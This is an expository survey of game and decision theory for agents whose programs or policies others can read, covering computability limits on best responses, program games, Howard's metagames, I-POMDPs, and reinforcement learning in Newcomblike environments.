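Agents that read each other face a more specific difficulty, which is that an agent may have to act suboptimally towards others simply because it is computable. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi credit this observation to Ken Binmore, whose *Modeling Rational Players* (1988) explored what it would mean to model rational players as computing machines.

When two cars meet at an intersection, car A does best by rushing if car B yields and yielding if B rushes. Suppose A's programmer claims that A can read any program for B and make the best response to it. This claim fails because B's programmer can write a program that runs A on B's own code and makes the same move as A. If both cars rush, A should have yielded, and if both yield, A should have rushed.

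A might also never reach a decision, for example because it tries to run B while B is running it. (Some ways around this regress use Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.) The outcome then depends on which moves the game assigns by default. If both cars yield by default, A has again failed to make a best response. If A yields by default and B rushes by default, A has made the best response. With those second defaults, a program exists that makes a best response to every opponent. The impossibility therefore depends on the rule for default moves, which ordinary descriptions of games leave out.

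B's program is also a strange choice, since it guarantees a bad outcome for B as well. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a result that doesn't depend on such self-harm. In many repeated games with discounting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can play some strategies to which no program can play a best response. A best response exists as a function from histories to moves, but it isn't computable.

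Every finite controller has a best response that is also a finite controller. Finding it may take a more powerful machine, but a general-purpose program can always do it. Nachbar and Zame showed that general-purpose programs cannot always find best responses to one another.

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give a construction for games in which players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it works like this:

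1. Agent j cooperates in ordinary rounds as long as i does too. If i ever defects in one, j defects forever.
2. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. Test t concerns program number t in a list of all programs, run with its own number as input. If the program eventually outputs 0, i should cooperate in the test. If it eventually outputs anything else, i should defect. If it never halts, either move passes.
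3. Agent j doesn't know the answers in advance. In each round, it runs the programs from past tests a little further. If it discovers that i made the wrong move in any of them, it defects forever.

An agent that passes every test earns 3 points per round on average, because tests become so rare that they don't affect the average. An agent that fails even one test averages at most 1 point per round. Every test has at least one correct answer, so some strategy passes them all.

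No program can play that strategy. Suppose a program R did. Then another program could take a number n, work out R's move in test n, and output 1 if R cooperates and 0 if R defects. The tests go through every program, so R eventually faces this contrary agent, as program k in test k. If R cooperates in test k, program k outputs 1, so R should have defected. If R defects, program k outputs 0, so R should have cooperated.

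Agent i can know all of j's code and still be unable to respond optimally, because no best response is computable. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that j can have such a strategy in any two-player game where i has at least two actions and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives i a higher payoff than j could limit it to. This strategy forms an equilibrium with an uncomputable strategy for i, so j loses nothing by using it.

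How much this matters depends on how the agents value the future. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, a program can find a best response by trying every possibility. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* credits this observation to Megiddo and Wigderson (1986). With discounting, a program can get as close to the best response as it likes by ignoring the distant future. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no round is worth more than 5 points, all the rounds after round 100 are together worth less than 0.002 points. Nachbar and Zame's theorem therefore rules out only exact best responses, although the search over 100 rounds could still take trillions of years. If the agents instead value their long-run average payoff, the loss can be large. Dargaj and Simonsen report that Fortnow and Whang found a fast-running strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma to which no program can respond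 even approximately optimally in the long run.

These theorems assume that i knows j's strategy. If i has to learn it instead, i can assign a probability to each strategy in some class and update on what it sees. This works if the class includes j's strategy. But if j reasons in the same way, the class has to include best responses to beliefs about the class itself, and for a long time only small classes were known to have this property. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class that has this property and contains every computable strategy.

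Their agents use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It avoids the diagonal argument by sometimes answering at random. Suppose an agent asks whether it is more likely to cooperate than to defect, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The agent then cooperates exactly half the time, so neither answer misleads it about the odds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents of this kind come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game.

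No ordinary program can implement the oracle exactly, but the strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right probabilities. The program can never determine how close its approximations are.

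## Can a stochastic game imitate mind reading if the other agent's internals are put into the state?

The state of a stochastic game can contain anything a modeller likes, so an obvious way to let agents read each other is to put their memories or programs into the state and include them in what the agents observe. This works for memory, but it is harder to do for policies. The proofs, counts and constructions below are our own except where we name a source.

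### Why a fixed signal cannot reward a policy

The limit already appears in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with signals. Nature draws a state s with probability b₀(s). Each player i receives a signal oᵢ with probability Oᵢ(oᵢ | s), and then both players move at once. Player 1's policy π₁ gives the probability of each move after each signal, and π₂ does the same for player 2. The probability that player 2 receives the signal o₂ is

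Pr(o₂) = Σₛ b₀(s) · O₂(o₂ | s).

The right-hand side doesn't contain π₁, so player 2's signal has the same distribution whether player 1 always cooperates, always defects or does something in between. Player 2's move depends only on π₂ and the signal, so the move's distribution stays the same too.

The two signals may still be correlated, for example if both players see the same coin toss. Let q(o₁) be the probability that player 2 cooperates, given that player 1 has received o₁. It depends on b₀, the observation functions and π₂, but not on π₁. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), defecting after o₁ earns 1 + q(o₁) more than cooperating. A player who ever cooperates can therefore gain by defecting instead, so in every equilibrium both players defect after every signal they can receive.

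Player 1 has a reason to cooperate only if player 2's move varies with player 1's policy. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability p if player 1's policy is to cooperate, and with probability r if it is to defect. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4r from defecting. If p is 1, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when r is at most one half, so even a rather unreliable reader of policies could support cooperation. A fixed observation function makes p and r equal, so defecting is always better, because 1 + 4p is greater than 3p for every probability p.

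Duclaux and colleagues add the missing dependence with a transparency map. The map assigns a belief (a probability distribution over programs) to each program the opponent might submit, and player i's program receives that belief as input. If the map is constant, the input doesn't depend on the opponent's program, so player i is in effect choosing a move in the original game. If the map always puts probability 1 on the program the opponent submitted, the result is a program game. A fixed observation function corresponds to the constant map.

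In a game with more than one round, player 1's policy can affect what player 2 observes, but only through moves that player 1 has already made. This is also true under other definitions of a POSG. In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity*, the observation function takes only the state and the name of the agent. The observation function used by Kovařík and colleagues takes the old state, the joint action and the new state.

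Repetition can still make cooperation stable, because players can respond to a defection after it happens. For example, the "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. With our payoffs, two players who follow it are in equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least one half, because cooperating forever earns 3/(1 − γ) and defecting at once earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ). But Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Players in a one-shot game have no later round in which to respond to a defection.

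### Writing memory into the state

We can make memory readable by replacing the set of states S with S × M₁ × M₂, where Mⱼ is the set of agent j's possible memories, and letting agent i's observation function return j's current memory. Modellers often enlarge the state in this way. Kovařík and colleagues, for example, note that a hidden variable in the state can turn a game with random observations into one with deterministic observations. Goldsmith and Mundhenk store the game's entire history in each state.

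For agent i to genuinely read agent j's memory, the transition function has to copy each of j's observations into j's memory slot as j receives it. Agent i then sees everything that j has seen. If j instead fills in the slot by an action, the slot contains only a message, which may be false.

If both agents read each other, each reading has to refer to the previous round. Otherwise each agent's memory would have to contain a copy of the other's, which would contain a copy of the first. The state space also becomes large, since an agent that receives one of two observations per round can have more than a million different memories after 20 rounds.

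So an ordinary POSG can express state reading, but agent i still cannot see how agent j uses its memory. Suppose nature tosses a coin, writes the result into j's memory and shows it to i, and the two then play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The coin is part of s, so the proof above applies and both players defect.

We could also try storing j's decision. Agent j writes C or D into its memory, agent i reads it, and the transition function then carries out what j wrote, so i effectively sees j's move before choosing its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this game the farmer's dilemma, after David Hume's story of two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who receives help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

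The second farmer has four strategies, one for each way of responding to the first farmer's two moves. With our payoffs, and the first farmer's listed first, the game looks like this:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First farmer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

If the second farmer imitated, the first would do best to cooperate. But if the first cooperates, the second earns 5 by always defecting and only 3 by imitating. In the only equilibrium, the first farmer defects and the second always defects. According to the *Encyclopedia*, this remains true if a referee decides at random who moves first.

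An unconditional binding promise has the same weakness. In some games, a player gains by publicly giving up some of its actions in advance, because this removes a threat that would have kept others from cooperating. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no such promise by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table above, a first farmer who is bound to cooperate earns 0 against a second farmer who defects.

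The first farmer would need to know that the second one imitates, which is a fact about the second farmer's policy. Goldsmith and Mundhenk do build policies into the world, but to study how hard it is to decide whether one team of agents has policies that earn it a positive reward whatever an opposing team does. Their procedure guesses policies for the first team, then constructs a new game in which only the second team still makes choices. The new transition function determines the first team's moves from the guessed policies and the history in the state.

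In the new game, the first team is no longer a player, and its policies are constants in the transition function. The second team can therefore find the best response to them. But if the first team had different policies, the second team would be playing a different game, and it couldn't tell from any observation within either game which one it was in.

### Letting nature choose the policy

A single game can include several possible policies if nature draws the policy at the start. Bayesian games, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, treat private information similarly. Each player has a type, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe as all of the player's private information relevant to its decisions. If j's type is its entire program, the state includes that type, and i's observation function depends on it, then i can read j's policy, with or without noise.

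In the earlier example of two cars at an intersection, if one rushes and the other yields, the one that rushes earns 2 and the other earns 1. If both yield they earn 0, and if both rush they lose 10 each. Suppose j's program is drawn at random and is equally likely to always rush or always yield. Without a reading, i's best choice is to yield, which earns 0.5 on average. If i can read j's program, it yields when j rushes and rushes when j yields, for an average of 1.5. Policy reading therefore raises i's average payoff by one point.

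The drawback is that nobody in the game chooses j's program. A car that always rushes earns 2 here, because i reads its program and yields, while a car that always yields earns 1. A manufacturer would therefore build only cars that rush. In the model, half the cars yield anyway, because nature's probabilities are fixed. Kovařík and colleagues discuss a chance player, whose policy is fixed and publicly known and whose actions a modeller can merge into the transition function. If j's type is its whole program, j becomes part of this chance player.

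A type that covers only part of the policy doesn't help. Suppose nature draws j's temperament and j then chooses how to act on it. Agent i can read the temperament, but the distribution of i's readings doesn't depend on that choice. The first proof therefore applies here too, and both players still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Selection among programs can take the place of choice. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) imagines a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code. Howard counts two players as the same type if they run the same program. He credits the idea of recognising types to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their programs written on their foreheads as numbers. In Howard's example, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its opponent gets 0. Five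 programs always defect, and five cooperate only with copies of themselves, as CliqueBot does. When every program has played every other, each defector has 9 points and each of the others has 13.

The mix of types is fixed during each tournament, as in a Bayesian game, and changes only between tournaments, when less successful programs die out. This models how readable policies might spread, but no program in it chooses its policy knowing that others will read it.

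### Letting I-POMDP agents read each other

An I-POMDP's state already includes agent j's internals, and only the non-observability assumption prevents agent i from seeing them. Dropping that assumption lets i's observation function take the whole interactive state as input, so the factor Oᵢ(oᵢ | **a**, s′) in the belief update becomes Oᵢ(oᵢ | **a**, s′, mⱼ′). If j can't read i in return, the rest of the formula is unchanged.

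The tiger game shows how much reading another agent's belief can help. After hearing a growl on the left, i is 85% sure that the tiger is there. If one move remains, i should listen again, for a score of −1. If i can also see j's belief, then with probability 0.745, i finds that j also thinks the tiger is on the left, and opens the right-hand door. Otherwise the two growls cancel out and i listens. The expected score is now 4.72, so i gains 5.72 points on average by reading j's belief.

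But an agent can read only agents at lower levels than its own. If agent i is at level 2, its state space includes only models of j at levels 0 and 1. If j is also at level 2, then even a sensor that delivered j's complete code wouldn't help, because i has given that model a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can't raise it. Agent j has the same problem with i, and moving both agents to a higher finite level only moves the problem to that level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

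The same difficulty arises in other hierarchies of this kind. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an essay about agents that choose policies in response to policies, considers Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. An agent one level above its opponent does best by committing to go straight, because the opponent sees the commitment and swerves. Two identical agents that both reason this way crash. If each instead tries to work out the other's level and go one higher, neither ever finishes.

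The levels in J. V. Howard's programs come from running time. A program on a fast computer can calculate what a program on a slow computer will do, then make the same move. A slow program facing this strategy earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate. Two equally fast programs that try this on each other never finish. If each program only has to stop eventually, rather than within a time limit, then for every program there is another that simulates more steps and can predict its moves. Howard concludes that no program is superior to all the others.

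### Nigel Howard's metagames

Another Howard, Nigel Howard, made unequal levels part of the rules in games he called metagames. According to the *Encyclopedia*, his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality* was probably the first systematic study of strategies that depend on other strategies.

The construction starts with any game G between Row and Column. In the game CG, Row has the same strategies as in G, but Column chooses a function that gives a move for each of Row's strategies. The game RG reverses the roles. We can repeat these operations, so RC[PD] is the Prisoner's Dilemma with Column's choices extended first and then Row's.

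In C[PD], Column has the second farmer's four strategies and both players still defect. In RC[PD], Row chooses one of the 16 functions that assign a move to each of those four. One of them cooperates if Column imitates and defects otherwise, with these results:

| Column's strategy | Row's move | Column's move | Row earns | Column earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D | C | 5 | 0 |
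| Always defect | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| Imitate | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | D | C | 5 | 0 |

Column does best by imitating. Row can't gain by changing its response to an imitator either, because Column would imitate a defection and Row would earn 1 instead of 3. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, and both players cooperate. The farmer's dilemma has no such equilibrium because the first farmer, unlike Row, can't respond to the other player's strategy.

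Three of the 64 strategy pairs in RC[PD] are equilibria. In one, Row defects against everything and Column always defects. In the other two, Column imitates and both players cooperate. These two differ only in how Row would treat a player who always cooperates. In one, Row would exploit that player, which the *Encyclopedia* calls reciprocal cooperation and associates with the philosopher Peter Danielson. In the other, Row would cooperate with that player too, in line with David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization.

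RC[PD] avoids circularity because the two players condition on different things. Row's function takes Column's whole strategy and returns Row's move, and Column's strategy then takes that move and returns Column's move. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, write that only one player at a time can condition in Howard's metagames, while the other makes a fixed move. This describes C[PD] and R[PD], but in the *Encyclopedia*'s account of the higher games, both players condition, though never at the same level.

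Some readers doubted that Howard had resolved the dilemma. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that metagames leave the original paradox in place, since both players still do better if both play irrationally. The *Encyclopedia* questions how the players would settle on a level, which of them would be the imitator, and why a player who can see the other's intention should expect the other to carry it out if the other would do better by ignoring it. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, calls his solution descriptive rather than normative. On that reading, metagames show which outcomes are stable if players have these strategies and stick to them. They don't explain how one player's strategy becomes visible to the other, or what makes it binding.

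### Why both players cannot have every response

In Howard's hierarchy, a player has 2 moves in the original game, 4 strategies after one extension, 16 after two and 65,536 after three. After four, the number of strategies has 19,729 digits. There is no game at the top of the hierarchy where both players can respond in every possible way to each other's strategies.

Suppose player 1 has n₁ strategies and player 2 has n₂, and each player can choose between C and D. There are 2 to the power n₂ ways of assigning a move to each of player 2's strategies. If all of these are available to player 1, n₁ is at least 2 to the power n₂, which is larger than n₂. By the same reasoning applied to player 2, n₂ is larger than n₁, which is a contradiction. Cantor's theorem, which says that any set has more subsets than members, extends the argument to infinite sets of strategies.

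If both players choose from the same set of strategies, we can also name a missing response, which is to play the opposite of what the other player's strategy would do against itself. When a strategy that followed this rule met its own copy, it would have to do the opposite of what it does, so no strategy in the set can follow the rule. This is the same contradiction as with the contrary agent, except that the other player's strategy takes the place of a prediction.

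Any model of mutual reading therefore has to exclude some responses. Howard excludes them by level. Bastianello and Ismail instead let both players condition at once, but only on each other's moves. A player with m moves has m^k strategies, where k is the number of combinations of moves that the others can make. If each player has two moves, each has 4 strategies in a two-player game and 16 in a three-player game.

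The drawback is that some pairs of strategies don't determine what happens. If one player copies the other's move and the other plays the opposite of the first player's move, no pair of moves satisfies both strategies. If both players copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both strategies. Of the 16 pairs of strategies in the two-player game, 12 allow exactly one outcome, two allow two outcomes and two allow none.

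Bastianello and Ismail settle these cases with an extra rule. If one of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the others for every player, that outcome occurs. Otherwise, everyone receives the worst payoff in the game. Two imitators therefore earn 3 each, and neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Players could submit their strategies to a computer or a trusted third party, which would apply the rule.

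However, the result depends heavily on the rule for what happens when strategies clash. Bastianello and Ismail note that in games with four or more players, this rule can make *every* combination of moves an equilibrium, because the strategies can ensure that anyone who deviates alone causes a disagreement and receives the worst payoff. The rule also comes from outside the players, so two agents that had read each other would still need someone to tell them what it is.

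A third restriction is to allow only strategies that a program can carry out. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them in a list. There are too many functions from programs to moves to list this way, so programs can carry out almost none of the conceivable ways of responding to a program. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention a similar gap between an agent's possible types, which are uncountable, and the computable models of it, which are countable.

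Programs can still refer to one another without a fixed order of levels, because a program can take any other as input, including a copy of itself. But some programs never halt when they do this. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use a mutually halting set of programs, in which each program produces a move when given any program in the set as input. A program that plays the opposite of what its opponent does against itself can't belong to such a set, because it would simulate itself forever when it met a copy.

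### Making the program the first move

Choosing a program can itself be a move in a game. Suppose two designers, Alice and Bob, each submit a program from a finite, mutually halting set. The transition function writes both programs into the state, runs each one on the other's text and pays the designers according to the resulting moves. In symbols, if run(π₁ ‖ π₂) is the move that program π₁ makes after reading π₂, then designer i receives

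Uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = uᵢ(run(π₁ ‖ π₂), run(π₂ ‖ π₁)),

where uᵢ is the payoff in the original game. Duclaux and colleagues define program games in this way. The set of programs includes one for each fixed move, so the original game survives as a part of the new one. Since the new game is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium if the designers may randomise.

This is an ordinary game, and therefore a stochastic game in which each player makes a single decision. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, as when both designers submit CliqueBot. The proof about fixed signals doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what players can observe before they move. Bob still chooses without seeing anything that depends on Alice's choice, but the payoff table has changed, and defecting is no longer the best reply to everything Bob might submit.

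The approach also avoids the *Encyclopedia*'s worry about intentions, because a program committed to imitating cannot reconsider later. Danielson likewise treats conditional strategies as algorithms that define a kind of player, rather than as intentions that a player forms during the game.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the theory assumes rational designers and sidesteps how the program should learn or reason. Once Alice and Bob have submitted their programs, the transition function determines what happens, so nobody in the game has to decide what to do given that the other agent has read their code. The designers also choose among entire programs, and there are 2 to the power 1,000 texts of 1,000 bits, far too many for a payoff table. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* adds the practical objection that agents may be unwilling or unable to reveal their source code,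 and that their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible.

Agents that can rewrite their programs during play pose a further problem. We could have each agent submit a new program every round and show it to the others. The rule an agent uses to pick its next program is then its policy, and the others see the program but not the rule. If the designers choose that rule in the first move and the agents reveal it, the others can read the rule but still can't see how the designers chose it.

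### What each model can express

The table compares the models by what one agent can read about another. A policy that "a player chose" is one that someone in the game selected from alternatives.

| Model | Memory | Policy that nature fixed | Policy that a player chose | Can both agents read at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary POSG | No | No | No | No |
| POSG with memories in the state | Yes | No | No | Yes, one round late |
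| Bayesian game with programs as types | Yes, if the type includes it | Yes | No | Yes |
| I-POMDP without non-observability | Lower levels only | Lower levels only | Lower levels only | Not at equal levels |
| Howard's metagames | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes, from one level up | No |
| Program game, constant transparency map | No | No | No | No |
| Program game, exact transparency map | Yes, if it is part of the program text | Yes | Yes, but designers choose it | Yes, within a restricted set of programs |

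The claim that stochastic games can't express policy reading is therefore true in one sense and false in another. It is true if the game's players are the agents themselves and its policies are the rules by which they act. In that case, if two policies of agent j give the same move probabilities at every history that can occur, agent i observes the same things under both, whatever the modeller puts into the state. In particular, agent i's first move can't depend on which policy j has chosen.

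The claim is false if it means that no stochastic game has the same moves and payoffs as a game between programs that read each other, because the designers' game has them for any finite set of programs that all halt when they read each other. Kovařík and colleagues cover more complicated cases. They prove that every game in tree form corresponds to a stochastic game with partial observation, provided the players remember what they have learned and can keep track of time. But the tree has to include the choice of a program as a move, and the designer is the one who makes it. To keep the agents as the players and still let others read the policies they choose, a model has to make the observations, transitions or rewards depend directly on those policies.

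## What changes for an agent whose own policy is being read?

The simplest model of policy reading has one agent and an environment that responds to its policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, call this a Newcomblike decision process, or NDP. The agent sees the current state, and the process is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, as in the standard models, but the transition function T(s, a, π) and the reward function R(s, a, s′, π) also take the agent's policy π. The same action in the same state can therefore have different results under different policies.

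Bell and colleagues imagine a company whose self-driving cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The company finds that careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so it makes all its cars drive carefully every day. Once other drivers know this, they start cutting in front of the cars. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The company had measured the effects of careful driving under a random policy, and those effects are different when the cars always drive carefully.

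Game theorists might model the company as a leader that commits to a strategy and the other drivers as followers who respond optimally. In an NDP, the environment can respond in any way, so an NDP can also model drivers who misjudge small risks of a crash. But an NDP only helps choose the agent's policy, whereas a game also helps predict what the drivers will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

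In the NDP version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any randomising. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
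| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in every row because each row holds the policy fixed. But a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns $1,000 + $999,000p on average, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

Many reinforcement learning methods try each action, estimate what it earns, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If the learner one-boxes nine times in ten, its estimates approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing, so it begins to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays $1,000 higher. If the learner settles on a policy while still trying both actions, that policy will be two-boxing, which earns $1,000.

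These methods rely on the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of an optimal policy equals the value of the best action available under it. The equation fails in Newcomb's problem, where the optimal policy is worth $1,000,000 but the best action under it is worth $1,001,000.

The outcome also depends on how much the predictor can read. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. At 75% accuracy, one-boxing earns $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000, whatever the agent's policy. This is an ordinary decision process, and the learner that two-boxes when the predictor reads only its policy learns to one-box when the predictor also reads its random seed.

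### Policies that survive their own effects

Let q_π(a | s) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following π, in an environment that responds to the agent having policy π. The policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, every action that π might choose has the highest q_π. An agent with such a policy never has a reason to prefer a different action, given the environment's response to π.

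A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box. Bell and colleagues also describe a coordination game in which the agent's opponent draws its move from the agent's own policy. Each player earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. The three ratifiable policies are always a, which earns 2, always b, which earns 1, and a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 on average. The third is the worst of all possible policies, but it is ratifiable because a and b have the same expected payoff when the opponent's move is drawn from it.

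Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if it meets two conditions. It must eventually almost always choose an action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. If another action were better than those it had settled on, its estimates would eventually show this and its policy would change. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition if they keep exploring and the NDP is continuous, meaning that small changes in the policy have only small effects on transitions and rewards.

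Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic even when the environment has the agent's source code. Exact probabilities may be too hard to work out from the code, but a reader can estimate them by running the agent repeatedly, and these estimates change gradually with the policy.

If the learner stops exploring, the policy it converges to need only be *weakly* ratifiable, meaning that the actions it still takes must be equally good, but the others might be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, so a learner that gives up on two-boxing early can settle on one-boxing. Some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the environment also deducts 100(p − ½)² points, where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy sets p to 0.505.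 Action 1 is always worth a point more than action 2, so no learner of this kind can settle on that policy.

Research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies much the same problem. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), deploying a policy changes the rewards and transition probabilities. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal for the environment it brings about, which is essentially strong ratifiability. One way to find such a policy is to retrain repeatedly, each time treating the environment produced by the last deployed policy as fixed. With a suitable extra term in the objective, this converges if the environment responds smoothly enough. In Newcomb's problem, plain retraining would recommend two-boxing after the first deployment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy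 for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for aiming at stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the best policy instead.

### Why a coin helps against a reader

Every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises. The same is true of a POMDP if the agent remembers its history. If an agent picks one of several complete plans at random, its expected reward is a weighted average of the plans' expected rewards, so it can't do better than the best plan. This argument assumes that a plan's expected reward doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to choose it, which is false if the environment responds to the probabilities.

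Suppose a hider chooses between two places, and a seeker who has read the hider's policy then searches one of them. If the policy is deterministic, the seeker knows where to look and always finds the hider. If the hider chooses the first place with probability x, the seeker searches the more likely place, and the hider escapes with probability min(x, 1 − x). The hider does best by flipping a fair coin, which gives it a one-half chance of escaping.

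The coin helps only while the result stays private. If the seeker can read the random seed, the hider is back to 0. The same happens if the hider tosses the coin in advance and stores the result in memory the seeker can read.

Bell and colleagues use a similar problem, Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death is in the same city. Death has predicted the traveller's policy and copies its probabilities. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability x, Death goes there with probability x too. The traveller survives with probability 2x(1 − x), which is 0 for either deterministic policy and one half for a fair coin. The fair coin is the optimal policy here and also the only ratifiable one.

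There may be no ratifiable policy if the reader's response is discontinuous. Suppose the seeker searches the place the hider is more likely to choose, or the first place if both are equally likely. If the hider tosses a fair coin, the seeker searches the first place, so the hider would do better in the second. Under any other policy, the seeker searches the more likely place, so the hider would do better in the other one. The fair coin is still the best policy, but no policy is ratifiable.

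It is less clear that rationality *requires* randomising. Some theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by acting differently. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always one-boxes has a regret of $1,000 in every round, while one that always two-boxes has none. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) rejects the requirement that agents randomise to minimise regret, partly because minimising regret can mean minimising the reward an agent receives.

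### Learners that never settle

A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it explores. Because it always favours one action, it can't choose Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, so its policy never converges in that problem if it keeps exploring.

A softmax learner can randomise between actions, and it changes their probabilities gradually as its estimates change. A "temperature" that falls over time controls how much it randomises. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still earns 5 points, compared with 10 for escaping. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature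 fell slowly enough.

But slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to that policy, what it learns tends to push it away. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges.

A simpler example from Bell and colleagues is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same move probabilities as the agent, where the winner earns 1 point and the loser loses 10. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors looks best, and then rock again. In simulations, softmax and ε-greedy learners kept cycling, but Bell and colleagues could not prove that they always do. The only ratifiable policy mixes the moves equally and loses 3 points per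 round on average, whereas an agent that always played the same move would draw every round and lose nothing.

A learner whose policy never converges can even earn more than one whose policy does. Suppose an ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem favours one-boxing, rarely explores, and averages all its past rewards for each action. Its occasional experiments with two-boxing earn about $1,001,000 each, so the average for two-boxing eventually overtakes the average for one-boxing and the learner switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner receives $1,000. This one result cancels out about a thousand successful experiments, so the learner switches back, and over time it one-boxes almost always. A learner that starts out favouring two-boxing, however, finds the opaque box empty when it tries one-boxing, and may never switch. Bell and colleagues prove several conditions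 that long-run action frequencies must satisfy, and these allow both outcomes.

### Environments that run the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2022) studies extended environments, which can read even more. An extended environment is a function μ(π, h) that takes the agent π and the history h so far and returns the next observation and reward. It can run a copy of the agent on any history, including one that could never happen. According to *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022), an NDP can query the agent's current policy, while an extended environment can also test how the agent would act if it had been trained differently.

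Two agents that always behave identically can earn different rewards. Suppose one agent always chooses *a*. The other does too, but it would choose *b* in the second round if it had chosen *b* in the first, which it never does. No ordinary environment can distinguish them. But Alexander and colleagues construct an extended environment that runs each agent on the history where it chose *b* first and gives it 1 point if it then chooses *a*, so only the first agent gets the point.

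An ordinary environment can't do this by rewinding itself and sending the agent down another path, because the agent would still remember the first path, and that memory could affect what it does on the second.

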